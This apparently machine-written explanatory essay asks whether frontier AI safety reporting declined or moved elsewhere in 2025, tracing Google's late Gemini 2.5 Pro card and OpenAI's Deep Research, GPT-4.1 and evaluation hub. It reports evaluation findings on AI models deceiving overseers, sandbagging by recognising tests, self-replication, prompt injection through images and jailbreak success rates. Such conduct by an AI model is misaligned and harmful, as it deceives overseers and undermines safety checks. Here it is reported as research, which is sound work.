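# Did public safety documentation for frontier AI decline in 2025, or move to other places?

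## What safety documentation is, and what would count as a decline or a shift

Safety documentation in artificial intelligence (AI) means the documents in which a developer describes what a model can do, where it fails, how the company tested it for harm and what protections are in place. The best-known kind is the report released with a new model. For the most capable models, this report is one of the few sources outsiders have on whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and on how the company tested for those risks.

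In 2025 several leading developers released models with late, short or missing safety reports, and critics accused them of backsliding. Other kinds of safety document became more common that year. The public may therefore have learned less, or learned about as much from different places. To tell which, one has to know what the documents are for, what they used to contain and what the companies had promised.

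### The documents and their readers

The first form of safety documentation was the model card, proposed by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Every released model would come with a one- or two-page record of who built it, what it is and is not for, how well it performs, and for which groups of people it performs worse. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and the failures were discovered only after the systems were in use. The cards were meant for software developers, policymakers, companies deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by its decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask anyone to reveal proprietary training methods. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments.

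Unlike a smile detector, a large language model has many uses, and it reaches users inside a product with filters, usage rules and monitoring. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. A system card describes the whole car. In practice, companies use the names inconsistently. OpenAI and Anthropic call their release reports system cards, Google and Meta call theirs model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that do a similar job. A "system card" is therefore not necessarily fuller than a "model card". There is also no agreed standard format, which, as *Blueprints of Trust* points out, makes products hard to compare.

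A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first framework to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. Most frameworks set capability thresholds. In OpenAI's, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Tests of whether a model has reached a threshold are called dangerous-capability evaluations.

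A framework applies to all of a company's models, so outsiders need the release report to learn where a particular model falls within it and to check whether the company followed its own policy. They also need the report to learn how hard testers tried to draw out the model's full capabilities. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to do so.

Other documents can contain some of this information. A risk report is separate from the system card and makes a case for how large a risk is, given the model's capabilities and the safeguards in place. An evaluation hub is a web page where a developer posts and updates test results for several models. Third-party evaluations are tests by an organisation other than the developer, before or after release. A government filing is a document that a developer sends to a public authority, which may or may not publish it.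 These categories can overlap. For example, in March 2026 METR published an outside review of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its model Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at their release. The cutoff is a matter of choice, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include models up to a year behind the best. They list users, investors, insurers and policymakers among the people who need to know whether promised safeguards exist, and they doubt that public documents can ever be enough for these people. Such documents rarely give a test's precise conditions or let readers judge whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

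### What a release report contained before 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with GPT-4 in March 2023, shows the starting point for judging any later decline or shift. It is about 60 pages long and covers twelve risk areas, including invented facts, bias, weapons, cybersecurity and economic effects. More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI probe the model. The card compares an early version that had few protections with the launched version, so readers can see what the model could do and how much the safeguards changed its behavior.

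To assess weapons risks, testers put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy, though its multi-step instructions were often vague or wrong. Outside cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building working attacks on them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective at this. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up a language model on a new server. OpenAI published the finding and noted that ARC could not give the model extra training for the tasks and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems. A reliable judgement would need further experiments.

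The card is candid but rather thin. Its weapons section does not give the number of questions or explain how the answers were scored, so an outsider could not have repeated the test. OpenAI called the card "not comprehensive" and its examples cherry-picked. Comparing 2025 with an idealized 2023 would overstate the earlier standard.

By 2024 the expected contents had grown. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* covers work with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, and an evaluation under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. But the card came out after the model, which shows that late reports predate 2025. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024, with its new voice features to follow, and the testing in the card continued until late June.

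A fair baseline is a report published at or near a model's release. It would include dangerous-capability results that readers can compare with the company's framework, some outside testing, a description of the safeguards, and a statement of what the tests could not establish.

### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The sixth, as set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations the company ran, serious limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Companies had to include results on dangerous capabilities only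 "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

The text gives companies a duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public, and to publish the results of their assessments. The word "before" applies only to the safety work, so the text sets no deadline for publishing.

The July text was also narrow in scope. It covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so, read literally, a company releasing the second-best model in the world did not have to publish a report on it. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the point of comparison to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The new wording covers a trailing company's new flagship but still leaves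 out any model weaker overall than its maker's best.

Wang and colleagues found the wording of these commitments too vague to score companies on directly, so they broke it into 30 yes-or-no indicators, seven of them on public reporting. They also found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor compliance. The commitments, which the Biden administration had secured, remained in place in 2025 even though the next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

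The second set of promises came in May 2024, when the UK government and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the text kept by the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm a list of current best practices, including to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promised public transparency about how they assess and manage severe risks, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share anything withheld on those grounds with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

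The only deadline in the Seoul text is for safety frameworks, which each company was to publish "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", held in February 2025. The companies also undertook to assess risks before deploying a model, but set no deadline for telling the public what they found. Anthropic separately promised to report at launch. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, written when Claude 2 was its newest model, the company undertakes to release model cards "as part of all future model releases".

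So it was hard to say that a late report breached the wording of either joint agreement, but never publishing a report for a model clearly within scope did breach the White House wording.

### The dispute

In April 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) brought the complaint to a wide audience. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the reporters that safety standards were falling across the industry as companies competed to be first. She argued that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, found the lapses especially disappointing because the companies had made their promises voluntarily, and he later wrote of a "race to the bottom". OpenAI had already listed racing dynamics that lead to "a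 decline in safety standards" among its concerns in the GPT-4 card.

Developers responded to criticism in several ways. Google described the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model as "forthcoming". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that the company rejected the charge of broken promises as "inaccurate" and planned to publish its fuller reports "once per model family". OpenAI's position was that GPT-4.1, which it called "not a frontier model", did not need a report.

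The remaining reply is that the information is in another document. It appears more in companies' actions than in their spokespeople's statements. When the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked how companies identify AI risks, Anthropic (2025) directed readers to sections of its own web hub. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card is an addendum that updates a baseline set of safety measurements and refers readers to an earlier GPT-5 document.

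These replies do not all answer the same objection. If a model really was out of scope, its developer broke no promise, but the public still has no report. Much of the 2025 argument conflated whether companies kept their word with whether the public could learn as much as before.

### Decline, shift and two other possibilities

*Decline* means the public gets less safety information about comparable models, counted across all outlets. *Shift* means information moves from the system card to other outlets, in comparable detail and in time to be used.

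A shorter card is therefore not a decline by itself, because the count also includes hubs, risk reports and outside evaluations. "Comparable" means comparing a company's new flagship with its previous flagship, not with a small, cheap model. "In time to be used" is the loosest part of the definition because it depends on the reader. A researcher who wants to object to a release needs the evidence at launch, a business needs it before signing a contract, and a historian can wait for years. A reasonable minimum is that the information is published while people are still deciding whether to use the model.

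If documentation declined, a search of every outlet will find less about a 2025 model than about its predecessor, and what was missing at launch will mostly stay missing. If it shifted, readers will be able to find anything missing from a model's card somewhere else, in about as much detail and not much later. Both could be true of different material, for example if a company moved its test scores to a web page but stopped explaining its methods anywhere.

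There may also have been no single trend, with some developers publishing more and others less, in which case an industry average would describe none of them. Developers already differed widely before 2025. On public evidence up to the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI at 83% across all eight White House commitments and Apple at 13%, with a mean of 53%. Apple is hardly a frontier developer, so the range overstates the spread among the leaders, but divergence in 2025 has to mean that the gap widened.

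Or the information may have moved to governments and out of public view. The Seoul wording allows this, and new laws in places such as California and the European Union require developers to send governments more. Outsiders could then read detailed documents only in part or not at all. This would be a decline by the definition above, even if officials know more than ever. It need not be a loss for safety, since Brundage and colleagues argue that many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. But they propose that independent auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions, and a private filing gives the public no such conclusions.

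### Four questions and an invented case

For any particular model, four questions sort these possibilities out:

1. Was a document available at release?
2. If not, how late was it?
3. What did it contain about dangerous capabilities and test methods?
4. Did what was missing become public elsewhere?

Answering the first two questions requires only dates and a definition of "release" that covers models that come out first as previews. The third is harder because the claim that a model stayed below a threshold is a conclusion, and a reader who wants to check it needs to know what the tests were, who ran them and which version of the model they tested. The ARC passage in the GPT-4 card gives most of that information in a page or two. Answering the fourth requires looking through the other outlets and noting dates there too.

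Page counts alone don't show whether safety documentation has declined or moved. Suppose a developer publishes a 40-page card with its first model: ten pages on dangerous-capability tests, ten on safeguards, ten on everyday harms such as bias, and ten of sample conversations. It releases its next model with a ten-page card and publishes a separate 30-page report two months later. The total is 40 pages for both models, whether or not the later documents cover the same topics.

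In one version of the story, the new card covers everyday harms, and a report two months later gives the dangerous-capability tests and the safeguards in full. If the company replaces the model after six months, the content has shifted, but readers went without the most important results for a third of the model's time as the flagship. If the company replaces it after two months, the report came too late for almost anyone choosing a model, so it doesn't meet the definition of a shift.

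If the card is just as short, but the 30 pages instead restate company policy and add one line saying that the model stayed below every threshold, the public has permanently lost ten pages of test evidence. That is a decline, even though the total number of pages has not changed.

Alternatively, the ten-page card might contain all the dangerous-capability tests and their methods, leaving safeguards, bias and sample conversations for the later report. A critic counting pages on launch day would report a cut of three quarters, even though a biosecurity researcher could already find every weapons test in the card.

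## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro: a report that came late and in parts

Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model when the company released it to the public on 25 March 2025. Google advertised that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no model card with it. Over the next three months, the company released a short card, a much longer version, and a technical report on the 2.5 family. Two research papers supplied some of the test methods. Most of what critics found missing in April later became public, so the disagreement is largely about how long people should have had to wait, and about who tested the model and when.

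### The timeline

Google labelled the March release "experimental" and later versions "preview". On 17 June it declared the model generally available, meaning finished and supported for business customers. Google and its critics disagree about whether the March release or the June declaration should have triggered a safety report, so the table counts from both dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after public release | Relative to general availability |
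|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google opens the model to the public without a card | 0 | 84 days before |
| 16 April | Google publishes the first card | 22 | 62 days before |
| 28 April | A 17-page version adds dangerous-capability results | 34 | 50 days before |
| 9 May | Google updates the card for a revised model | 45 | 39 days before |
| 17 June | General availability | 84 | 0 |
| Late June | Technical report on the 2.5 family | about 90 | within two weeks after |
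| 29 August | Press report names some of the outside testers | 157 | 73 days after |

The dates of the release and of the first two versions of the card come from TIME. The date of the technical report comes from Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Kahn and Nolan counted six pages in the first card, while TIME counted eight. The card has an unnumbered cover and seven numbered pages, the last nearly empty, so either count is defensible.

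### What the first card left out

The 16 April card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), consists mostly of benchmark scores and general description. Its safety results are five automated scores, each expressed as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, Google reported that the new model broke its text safety policies 3.6 percentage points less often than the old one, but did not give either model's rate. Google listed refusing too many harmless requests and sounding "preachy" as known safety limitations.

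There were no results on chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research or deception. Such testing appeared only in a list of evaluation types, where one item mentioned the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks. Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Peter Wildeford, who helped found the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was disappointed by how little the card contained, as was Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project. One complaint, that the card did not mention the framework at all, was slightly inaccurate. The card did mention it, but a bare mention is of little use to anyone assessing risk. Woodside made the more serious point that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024.

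Kevin Bankston, the think-tank adviser who wrote of a "race to the bottom", saw two possible explanations for the gap. Either Google had not finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or it had finished and was withholding results until the model reached all users.

### What the longer card added

Google put the results of the "coming soon" report into the model card twelve days after the card's first version, and never issued the report separately. By 9 May, Google had removed the promise of regular dangerous-capability reports from the card's introduction. Ten of the 17 pages in the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covered tests under the framework.

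The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level as an early warning. One critical level is the point at which a model makes high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for this one. Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the level itself, and committed to testing more often and speeding up its protections. This was probably the most important safety finding about the model, and the public had been using it for 34 days before Google published any of these results.

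The detail behind the conclusions varies by area:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model outscored earlier Gemini models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Specialists also judged its open-ended answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They found some of them more precise and potentially usable, but the model did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps. Google ran no open-ended chemistry questions of its own. Its outside testers covered chemistry, and Google left all of their results out of the card.
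- **Cyberattacks.** In exercises where the model must break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information, it solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. On a newer benchmark modelled on real attacks it solved 6 of 8, 11 of 28 and 4 of 12.
- **AI research.** Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public benchmark of machine-learning engineering, and the model averaged roughly 10 to 30% of expert human performance. Google had no dedicated test of whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. Its answer in the text is "Likely no", which the summary table turns into a plain "not reached".
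- **Deceptive alignment**, the risk that a model works against its overseers while appearing cooperative. The model passed two of five stealth challenges, which require it to pursue a hidden objective without getting caught, and two of eleven on situational awareness, which test whether it can work out and alter the conditions it runs under. On two stealth challenges its success rate was similar to that of humans.

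The card provides a respectable amount of evidence, including the definition of each level, the type of test and, in most areas, the scores. But the results are mainly for the March model. Google added a revised version, labelled 05-06 for 6 May, to the card within three days of releasing it. It reran only part of the cyber testing on that version, and in the other areas it inferred from the March results that the new version was unlikely to reach a critical level.

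The ordinary safety scores for the same March model also changed between the April and May cards. The improvement in following instructions safely shrank from 12.6% to 4.3%, while the reduction in text violations grew from 3.6 to 7.0 points. Google said that it had improved its evaluations and that the new figures were not comparable with those in earlier cards. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from better measurement.

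### What moved into separate papers

The most detailed material on deception is in a 45-page study of stealth and situational awareness by Phuong and colleagues (2025), which came out in early May. Google's model card gives only high-level findings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found details of the test methods, including how the testers set up the model to reason and plan, in the paper but not in the card.

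By contrast, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) published the evaluation framework for the newer cyber benchmark in March, weeks before Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. They set out to cover the whole course of an attack, and the benchmark measures four skills: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden.

Google linked both papers from the May card, so an attentive reader could find them. The card is inconsistent, though, because it refers to an "upcoming paper" for details of the stealth tests and then cites that paper as published a few lines later. The April card linked to neither paper.

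Outsiders can examine some of these tests. Google released its medium-difficulty hacking challenges as open source, and RE-Bench was already public. But the newer cyber benchmark uses 50 challenges from a vendor that Google does not name, and the card does not include the weapons questions that specialists judged. Google has a good reason to keep the weapons questions private, but readers then have to rely on its summary in the area where a mistake could kill the most people.

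Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the whole model family and repeats the finding that 2.5 Pro reached no critical level. The Future of Life Institute's comparison cites both the report and the model card on cyber and AI research, about seven pages in total. On weapons it cites only the card, so the June report added little for readers interested in biological risk.

### Did a preview need a report?

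Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the company's main defence on 3 April. According to TIME, she described experimental releases as a limited way to collect feedback and improve a model before its production launch. She said Google would publish a model card at that launch and had already run its safety tests.

The release was not limited, however. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Google also published its dangerous-capability results 50 days before general availability, earlier than Doshi's timetable called for. This showed that Google could publish them while the model was still in preview.

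Google made a better argument in the longer card. The company sets alert thresholds below critical levels so that it doesn't have to run every test on every version. If one model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next round of testing will stay below the critical level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 would stay below the critical level, and according to Google's own evidence, it did.

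But the public could not examine the Gemini 2.0 results in March. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index has no card for it. Google had therefore already used the preview argument to leave one model without a card, and was now relying on unpublished tests of that generation to reassure people about the next. It later published scores for 2.0 Pro with those for 2.5 Pro in the longer card.

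It is still unclear whether Google had finished the relevant tests by 25 March. In its 2 April statement to Nolan and Kahn, Google said it had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release, but did not mention tests under the framework. In the April card, Google included framework tests among the evaluations it had run "prior to release". The May card drops that phrase and describes the framework tests separately, which may only be an editing change. Neither card dates the tests, so Bankston's suspicion that Google released the model first and finished testing later has been neither proved nor refuted.

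### Was the charge of broken promises "inaccurate"?

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for reporting on a model, so their wording favours Google on timing. There is also a case for allowing a few weeks after launch, because a launch-day deadline might tempt a company to rush its tests. But a company that wants this extra time could announce it in advance, and in early April Google said only that a report was "forthcoming".

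Google's position is weaker on content. The White House text covers "public releases" and makes no exception for previews. It is hard to see how 2.5 Pro could have been out of scope, given Google's own claims about its performance. The exception for results that would be irresponsible to publish can't explain the gap in the first card, because Google published the missing results twelve days later.

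The clearest problem is how little Google disclosed about outside testers. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risk. Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, and Google did not address the question in its statement. The longer card mentions outside testers without identifying them.

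This omission was the main subject of a public letter on 29 August, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The campaign group addressed it to Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division. Sixty UK parliamentarians from several parties supported the letter, and the list has since grown to 63. The signatories, among them the former defence secretary Lord Browne, called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and identify each model's outside testers and the dates of their work.

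The letter is unfair to Google in one respect. The signatories wrote that only a "minimal" card appeared a month after release. The minimal card came after 22 days, and about a month after release Google replaced it with one containing about ten pages of evidence on dangerous capabilities. The signatories were right, however, that it had little substantive information about outside testing.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by other third parties. It also told TIME that the outside experts included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the UK institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. That was too late for the institute to warn anyone before the release. Google gave no dates for the private firms, so it is unclear whether they also received the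 model late. Reporters had asked about this in April, but the answer reached the public in a magazine article in August.

### Google's practice since

Google handled a powerful variant of the model more cautiously. It gave 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, to trusted testers first, and SecurityBrief US quotes the company as "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" before a wide release. Deep Think has its own model card, dated 1 August 2025, and Google's index lists another for 2.5 Computer Use. Bankston's fear that reporting "once per model family" would leave specialised versions undocumented therefore did not come true, at least in that the cards exist.

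The next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, came out on 18 November 2025 with a model card on the same day. Google says its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives more information than earlier cards about training data, distribution and intended uses. Google published the detailed evidence on severe risks separately that month in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, named after the Frontier Safety Framework. The report covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes what Google calls an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page now directs readers to safety reports for full results and to model cards for summaries.

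This is much closer to moving documentation elsewhere than anything Google did in the spring, because the card became a summary and the evidence was published separately at about the same time. The problem with outside testers remained. According to a complaint posted on the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Google still did not name them, so readers could not judge whether they were reputable or ask them to confirm Google's account.

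In 2026 Google's major public models had cards, but the index is a poor guide to how promptly Google published them, because it gives the date of each card's latest update rather than its first publication. It lists 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and doesn't show that the model spent three weeks without a card. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it lists 19 February 2026. According to the passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that model was stronger at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and again passed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level.

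Cards for the smaller Flash models take more work to read. For more on limitations or acceptable use, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card refers them to the one for 3.5 Flash. The information is public, but readers have to put it together from three documents.

The Gemini 4 Argon card and a company post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, are both dated 13 October 2026. Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) the same month. The report's section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk runs to about ten pages, compared with fewer than three in the 2.5 Pro card. It covers independent outside testing and whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed on them.

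The preview question came up again in a different form on 28 October, when Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented it as Google's strongest model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that people who defend computer networks got access first. Google's index, with entries up to 5 November, had no separate card for Carbon. Google may have documented the model elsewhere, and it had a better case for delay than in March 2025, because this release really was limited. Carbon was not yet deployed under the definition in the lawmakers' letter. A rule that depends on public access can therefore leave a company's most capable model without a card while selected customers are already using it.

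### The four questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro

**Was a document available at release?** No.

Google published the first model card 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the dangerous-capability results 34 days after. The model remained Google's flagship for 238 days, until Gemini 3 Pro replaced it, so the results were missing for about a seventh of that time. They came soon enough for most businesses choosing a model, but too late for anyone who might have objected to the release.

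At first, the report contained almost nothing about dangerous capabilities or how Google tested for them. From 28 April it included results in all four areas of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, with good detail on cyber and AI research, less on weapons, and only an outline of the methods for testing deception.

Google published the main missing results in a later version of the same model card, so they were mostly delayed rather than moved elsewhere. The methods for testing stealth did move, to a paper that Google linked from the card. The names of some outside testers became public only through the press, five months after release.

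## OpenAI's missing cards and its evaluation web pages

OpenAI launched a web-research tool, Deep Research, without a system card, seven weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. In April 2025 the company released GPT-4.1 and declined to write a card for it. In August it published a long card for GPT-5 on launch day. Between the last two releases, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of safety scores that included GPT-4.1. The hub is the first place to look for any information that moved out of OpenAI's system cards in 2025.

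### Deep Research

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that reads websites for up to about half an hour and then writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released on its own. OpenAI launched the tool on 2 February 2025 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, and promised it to cheaper tiers later (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI told Zvi Mowshowitz, who had asked about the missing card, that it had tested the model, rated it "Medium" risk under its Preparedness Framework, and would publish a card "when we widen access to Plus users", the tier below Pro. He published the statement in *We're in Deep Research*. He also learned that OpenAI understood its obligations to require a card when it released a model to Plus users, free users or the API (the interface developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software),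 but not when it released one only to Pro users.

OpenAI kept to this, publishing the card on 25 February, 23 days after launch, when Plus users got access. But the Pro tier was open to anyone with $200, so the release was limited mainly by price. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and later lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, accepted that releasing a model in stages has value but denied that a high subscription price makes anything acceptable.

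The contents of the card strengthen his objection. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated the model Medium in all four risk categories the company then tracked: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It was the first OpenAI model rated Medium in cybersecurity. According to the card, some biology tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called this "slightly unsettling". OpenAI's statement in early February had given the Medium rating but not the warning about biological threats.

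The card is detailed. It lists 20 kinds of dangerous-capability test, and for many attacks it compares the model before and after OpenAI added protections. For example, malicious instructions hidden in an image made the model give a false location 18.5% of the time before the protections and 2.6% after. Paying customers used the tool for three weeks before OpenAI published this evidence. The delay doesn't show that OpenAI skipped its tests, because the company wrote that it had run its Preparedness tests before the Pro launch and spent the following weeks on further human and automated probing.

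### Why GPT-4.1 got no card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, at first only through the API. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), company spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said OpenAI would not publish a separate card for GPT-4.1 because it "is not a frontier model".

By the rule OpenAI had described in February, a new model in the API needed a card. The February rule depended on who could use a model. In April the company appealed to how capable the model was, which is a different test. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

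1. GPT-4.1 adds no new modality, meaning that it works with the same kinds of input and output as earlier models.
2. It has no capability beyond those of OpenAI's existing models.
3. A model that adds neither a modality nor a capability adds no significant risk.
4. The purpose of a system card is to report significant new risks.

Therefore GPT-4.1 needs no separate card.

The claim about modalities is hard to dispute. GPT-4.1 could take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, up from 128,000 for earlier GPT-4o models. The larger limit lets a developer load several large codebases into one request, but the input is still text.

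Whether the claim about capability holds depends on which models GPT-4.1 is compared with. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, it scored 48.1% on competition mathematics, against 87.3% for the reasoning model o3-mini, and it also trailed o3-mini on graduate-level science questions. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software problems, GPT-4.1 had the highest score in the table at 54.6%, ahead of o3-mini at 49.3% and the larger GPT-4.5 at 38.0%. OpenAI called it "a leading model for coding" and considerably better at powering agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The full o3, which OpenAI released later the same week, was stronger overall, so the claim is about right if o3 counts as an existing model.

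SWE-bench Verified complicates OpenAI's case, though. In the Deep Research card two months earlier, the company had cited performance on it as the reason for a Medium rating on model autonomy. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1's score on the benchmark but published no risk rating for the model.

The main problem is inferring risk from capability. In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, Mowshowitz argues that a faster and cheaper model can make a harmful use practical or profitable when it was neither before. GPT-4.1 mini, the smaller version, cost 83% less than GPT-4o and responded in nearly half the time. He also could not tell whether OpenAI had successfully applied its usual safeguards to GPT-4.1. A model less capable than o3 can still be easier to prompt into misbehaving. Two research teams, one led by Owain Evans of Oxford University and the other at the security startup SplxAI, later independently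 found signs that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, according to the encyclopedia article *GPT 4.1*.

Critics also had a different view of what a system card is for. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that cards are the industry's main tool "for describing what safety testing was done". On this view, even a low-risk model needs a card, because outsiders use it to find out that the developer tested the model. Thomas Woodside, the Secure AI Project co-founder who had criticised Google's card, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a report more important.

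The wording of the White House commitments favours OpenAI here, since GPT-4.1 was not its strongest model overall. Mowshowitz, who hated the precedent, conceded that GPT-4.1 carried "very little marginal risk" given what was already on the market. He would have accepted a single sentence saying that OpenAI had run its tests and found nothing new. OpenAI also had a suitable short format, since in March it had documented GPT-4o's image generation in an addendum to that model's card.

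OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not repeating every weapons test on GPT-4.1, but a poor one for publishing nothing about how well the model refuses harmful requests, because refusals have to be measured for each model.

### How the Safety Evaluations Hub works

OpenAI launched the hub on 14 May, 30 days after it released the GPT-4.1 model family as a product for developers. VentureBeat reported that on the same day OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and made GPT-4.1 mini the default small model for everyone, including people on the free tier.

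OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) has four groups of tests. Readers can choose a test and compare the scores of several OpenAI models. Scores run from 0 to 1. For most tests, the score is the share of cases in which the model did the right thing, but for hallucination rates, lower is better. The table gives GPT-4.1's results as VentureBeat reported them at launch.

| Group | What OpenAI measures | GPT-4.1 |
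|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Avoiding unsafe answers to standard requests | 0.99 |
| | The same, with harder requests | 0.86 |
| Jailbreaks | Resisting the strongest attacks in StrongReject, an academic benchmark | 0.23 |
| | Resisting attacks that human testers wrote | 0.96 |
| Hallucinations | Accuracy on SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.40 |
| | Accuracy on PersonQA, questions about people | 0.63 |
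| Instruction hierarchy | Obeying the system message when the user contradicts it | 0.71 |

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get around a model's safety training. The two jailbreak scores look contradictory, but part of the difference may come from how they are calculated. For StrongReject, the hub uses a measure called goodness@0.1, which counts only the most effective tenth of attack techniques against each harmful request. If a tester tries 30 techniques on one request and the model resists 27, its plain accuracy is 0.9. The most effective tenth is the three techniques that worked, so its goodness@0.1 on that request is zero.

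A score of 0.23 therefore means that the best published attacks usually worked, not that 77% of all jailbreaks succeed. The 0.96 is for a separate set of human-written attacks, and OpenAI describes no such worst-tenth rule for them. VentureBeat read the 0.96 as a sign that the model is safer in typical use, which is fair for ordinary users. But someone determined to misuse the model can look up the attacks that work, and for that person 0.23 is the more relevant number. GPT-4.1 also scored below o3 and the small GPT-4o mini on the published attacks, so the hub's results confirmed that a model without new capabilities can still have weaker defences.

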